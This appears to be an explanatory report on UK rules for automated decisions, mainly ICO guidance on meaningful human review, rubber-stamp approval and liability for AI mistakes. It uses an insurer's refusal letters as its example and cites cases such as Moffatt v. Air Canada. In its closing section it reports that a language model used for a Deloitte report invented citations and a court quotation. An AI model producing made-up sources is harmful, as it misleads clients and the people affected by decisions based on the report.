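The Act generally allows solely automated decisions with significant effects, but organisations must tell people about these decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. The rules are stricter for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. An insurer that automates claims on medical grounds would need either explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contractual need or legal authority.

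The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, says that for human involvement to be meaningful, the reviewer should consider the relevant facts, understand the system's limits and have the authority to change the outcome. This has to happen for every decision, before the organisation applies it. The ICO says spot checks aren't enough, because they would miss decisions about some people.

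| What the insurer's staff do | Meaningful involvement in the decision? |
|---|---|
| Settle the claim, then let a model write the letter | Yes |
| Check the model's refusal against the file and can change it | Yes |
| Approve refusals because the judge model passed them | No |
| Read a random sample after release | No |
| Reconsider a refusal when the customer asks | No, but this is one of the safeguards |

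The last row reflects a distinction in the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* between human involvement, which comes before the decision, and human intervention, which comes after it.

Not every automatic step is a decision. The ICO gives the example of a business that chooses which payment cards to accept and lets software apply the rule. Deducting the £500 that an insurance policy requires the customer to pay seems similar. But working out whether a pipe burst or leaked gradually takes judgement, and the ICO lists denial of insurance among the effects that may be significant.

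If 1,000 of the insurer's weekly letters are refusals, a ten-minute human check of each one against the file would take about 167 hours, half the present reading time. The insurer could instead automate the refusals and provide the safeguards. If 5% of refused customers asked for a human to reconsider, those reviews would take about eight hours. But customers who don't realise that a refusal is wrong are unlikely to ask.

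The guidance isn't final. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says it will inform a statutory code of practice. The contents page of the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still calls the guidance on automated decisions "forthcoming". Ministers can also issue regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, which could make the test stricter or looser.

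### Whether a signature is enough

Rules like these could encourage organisations to keep a person who approves everything. EPIC (2026), a US privacy group, raised this objection to the ICO's draft in June, fearing a loophole in which a person presses a button while the software makes all the meaningful decisions.

The regulators answer that such approval doesn't count. The European Commission excludes "cursory editorial approval", and the ICO treats a rubber-stamped decision as solely automated. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives a case study of recruitment software that marks candidates red, amber or green. A manager trained to review every score only glances at the red candidates before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button. The same would apply if a language model wrote an assessment of each candidate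 and the manager rejected people without reading their answers.

This largely meets EPIC's objection on paper, but a regulator still has to find out what the manager did. Most employers told the ICO that their software only supported decisions, but the evidence suggested that it was making them. Managers often seemed unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates' answers. In a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff that the ICO cites, 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

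The ICO tells organisations to record how a person was involved in each decision. Reading times can help show whether that person actually reviewed the case. If an insurer's claims handler approved 1,000 refusals in a 7.5-hour day, each took 27 seconds on average, which is too short to read a claim file. The insurer could also plant a few unjustified refusals and count how many the handlers reverse.

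UK law lets an organisation openly automate most decisions if it provides the safeguards, which reduces the incentive to fake a review. An organisation that fakes one will probably skip the safeguards and break the law. EPIC replies that regulators underestimate how hard it is to challenge a decision. People have to find the right process, gather evidence and wait, perhaps without housing or food support, and a job may have gone to someone else by then.

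The regulators' answer doesn't cover conscientious reviewers who still miss errors. The physicians who edited AI-drafted replies missed errors even though they had the expertise and authority that the ICO asks for. The law could therefore favour the insurer's staff over a judge model that catches more faulty letters. Human review still has advantages, as EPIC points out, because a person can explain their reasoning and it is clearer who is responsible when something goes wrong. But if the aim is to prevent wrong refusals, the insurer should use the judge model as well as the legally required reviewer.

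### Who answers for a mistake

An organisation can be liable for a model's mistake whether or not anyone reviewed the output. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a customer asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. But Air Canada's policy didn't allow claims after travel, and the airline refused the refund.

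A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told the customer. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that the customer had no duty to check its answer against another page on the same site. The airline had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is fairly ordinary, and the insurer would find it hard to avoid liability on the same grounds if a letter gave the wrong appeal deadline. *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* (Hodge, 2026) reports a similar warning from the UK data protection regulator that companies remain responsible for personal data even when AI acts autonomously.

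Review can matter in a negligence claim, because the organisation may have to show that it took reasonable care. A measured rate of errors caught, regular audits and prompt corrections would probably be better evidence than a reviewer's initials, though few courts have considered the question. Past audits could also count against an insurer if they showed that it knew about a fault in its letters and kept sending them.

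Permission to drop human approval doesn't remove liability. Utah's prescription agreements relax enforcement of licensing rules but leave patients' legal remedies in place. A patient harmed by a wrong renewal can still bring a claim, even if the agreement allowed the software to renew the prescription without a physician's approval.

Contracts can create further duties. Deloitte charged the Australian government about A$440,000 for a report on the computer system behind welfare penalties. An academic noticed that the report cited works that didn't exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October 2025 the government published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model, and the firm agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said the report's substance and recommendations hadn't changed.

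Deloitte lost money because its client had paid for reliable professional work, not because it broke a law specific to AI. A simple search for each cited work would have exposed the invented references. But a contract can also specify who checks the work. If the insurer has promised a business customer that a claims handler will read every letter, switching to a judge model would break that promise, even if fewer faulty letters went out.
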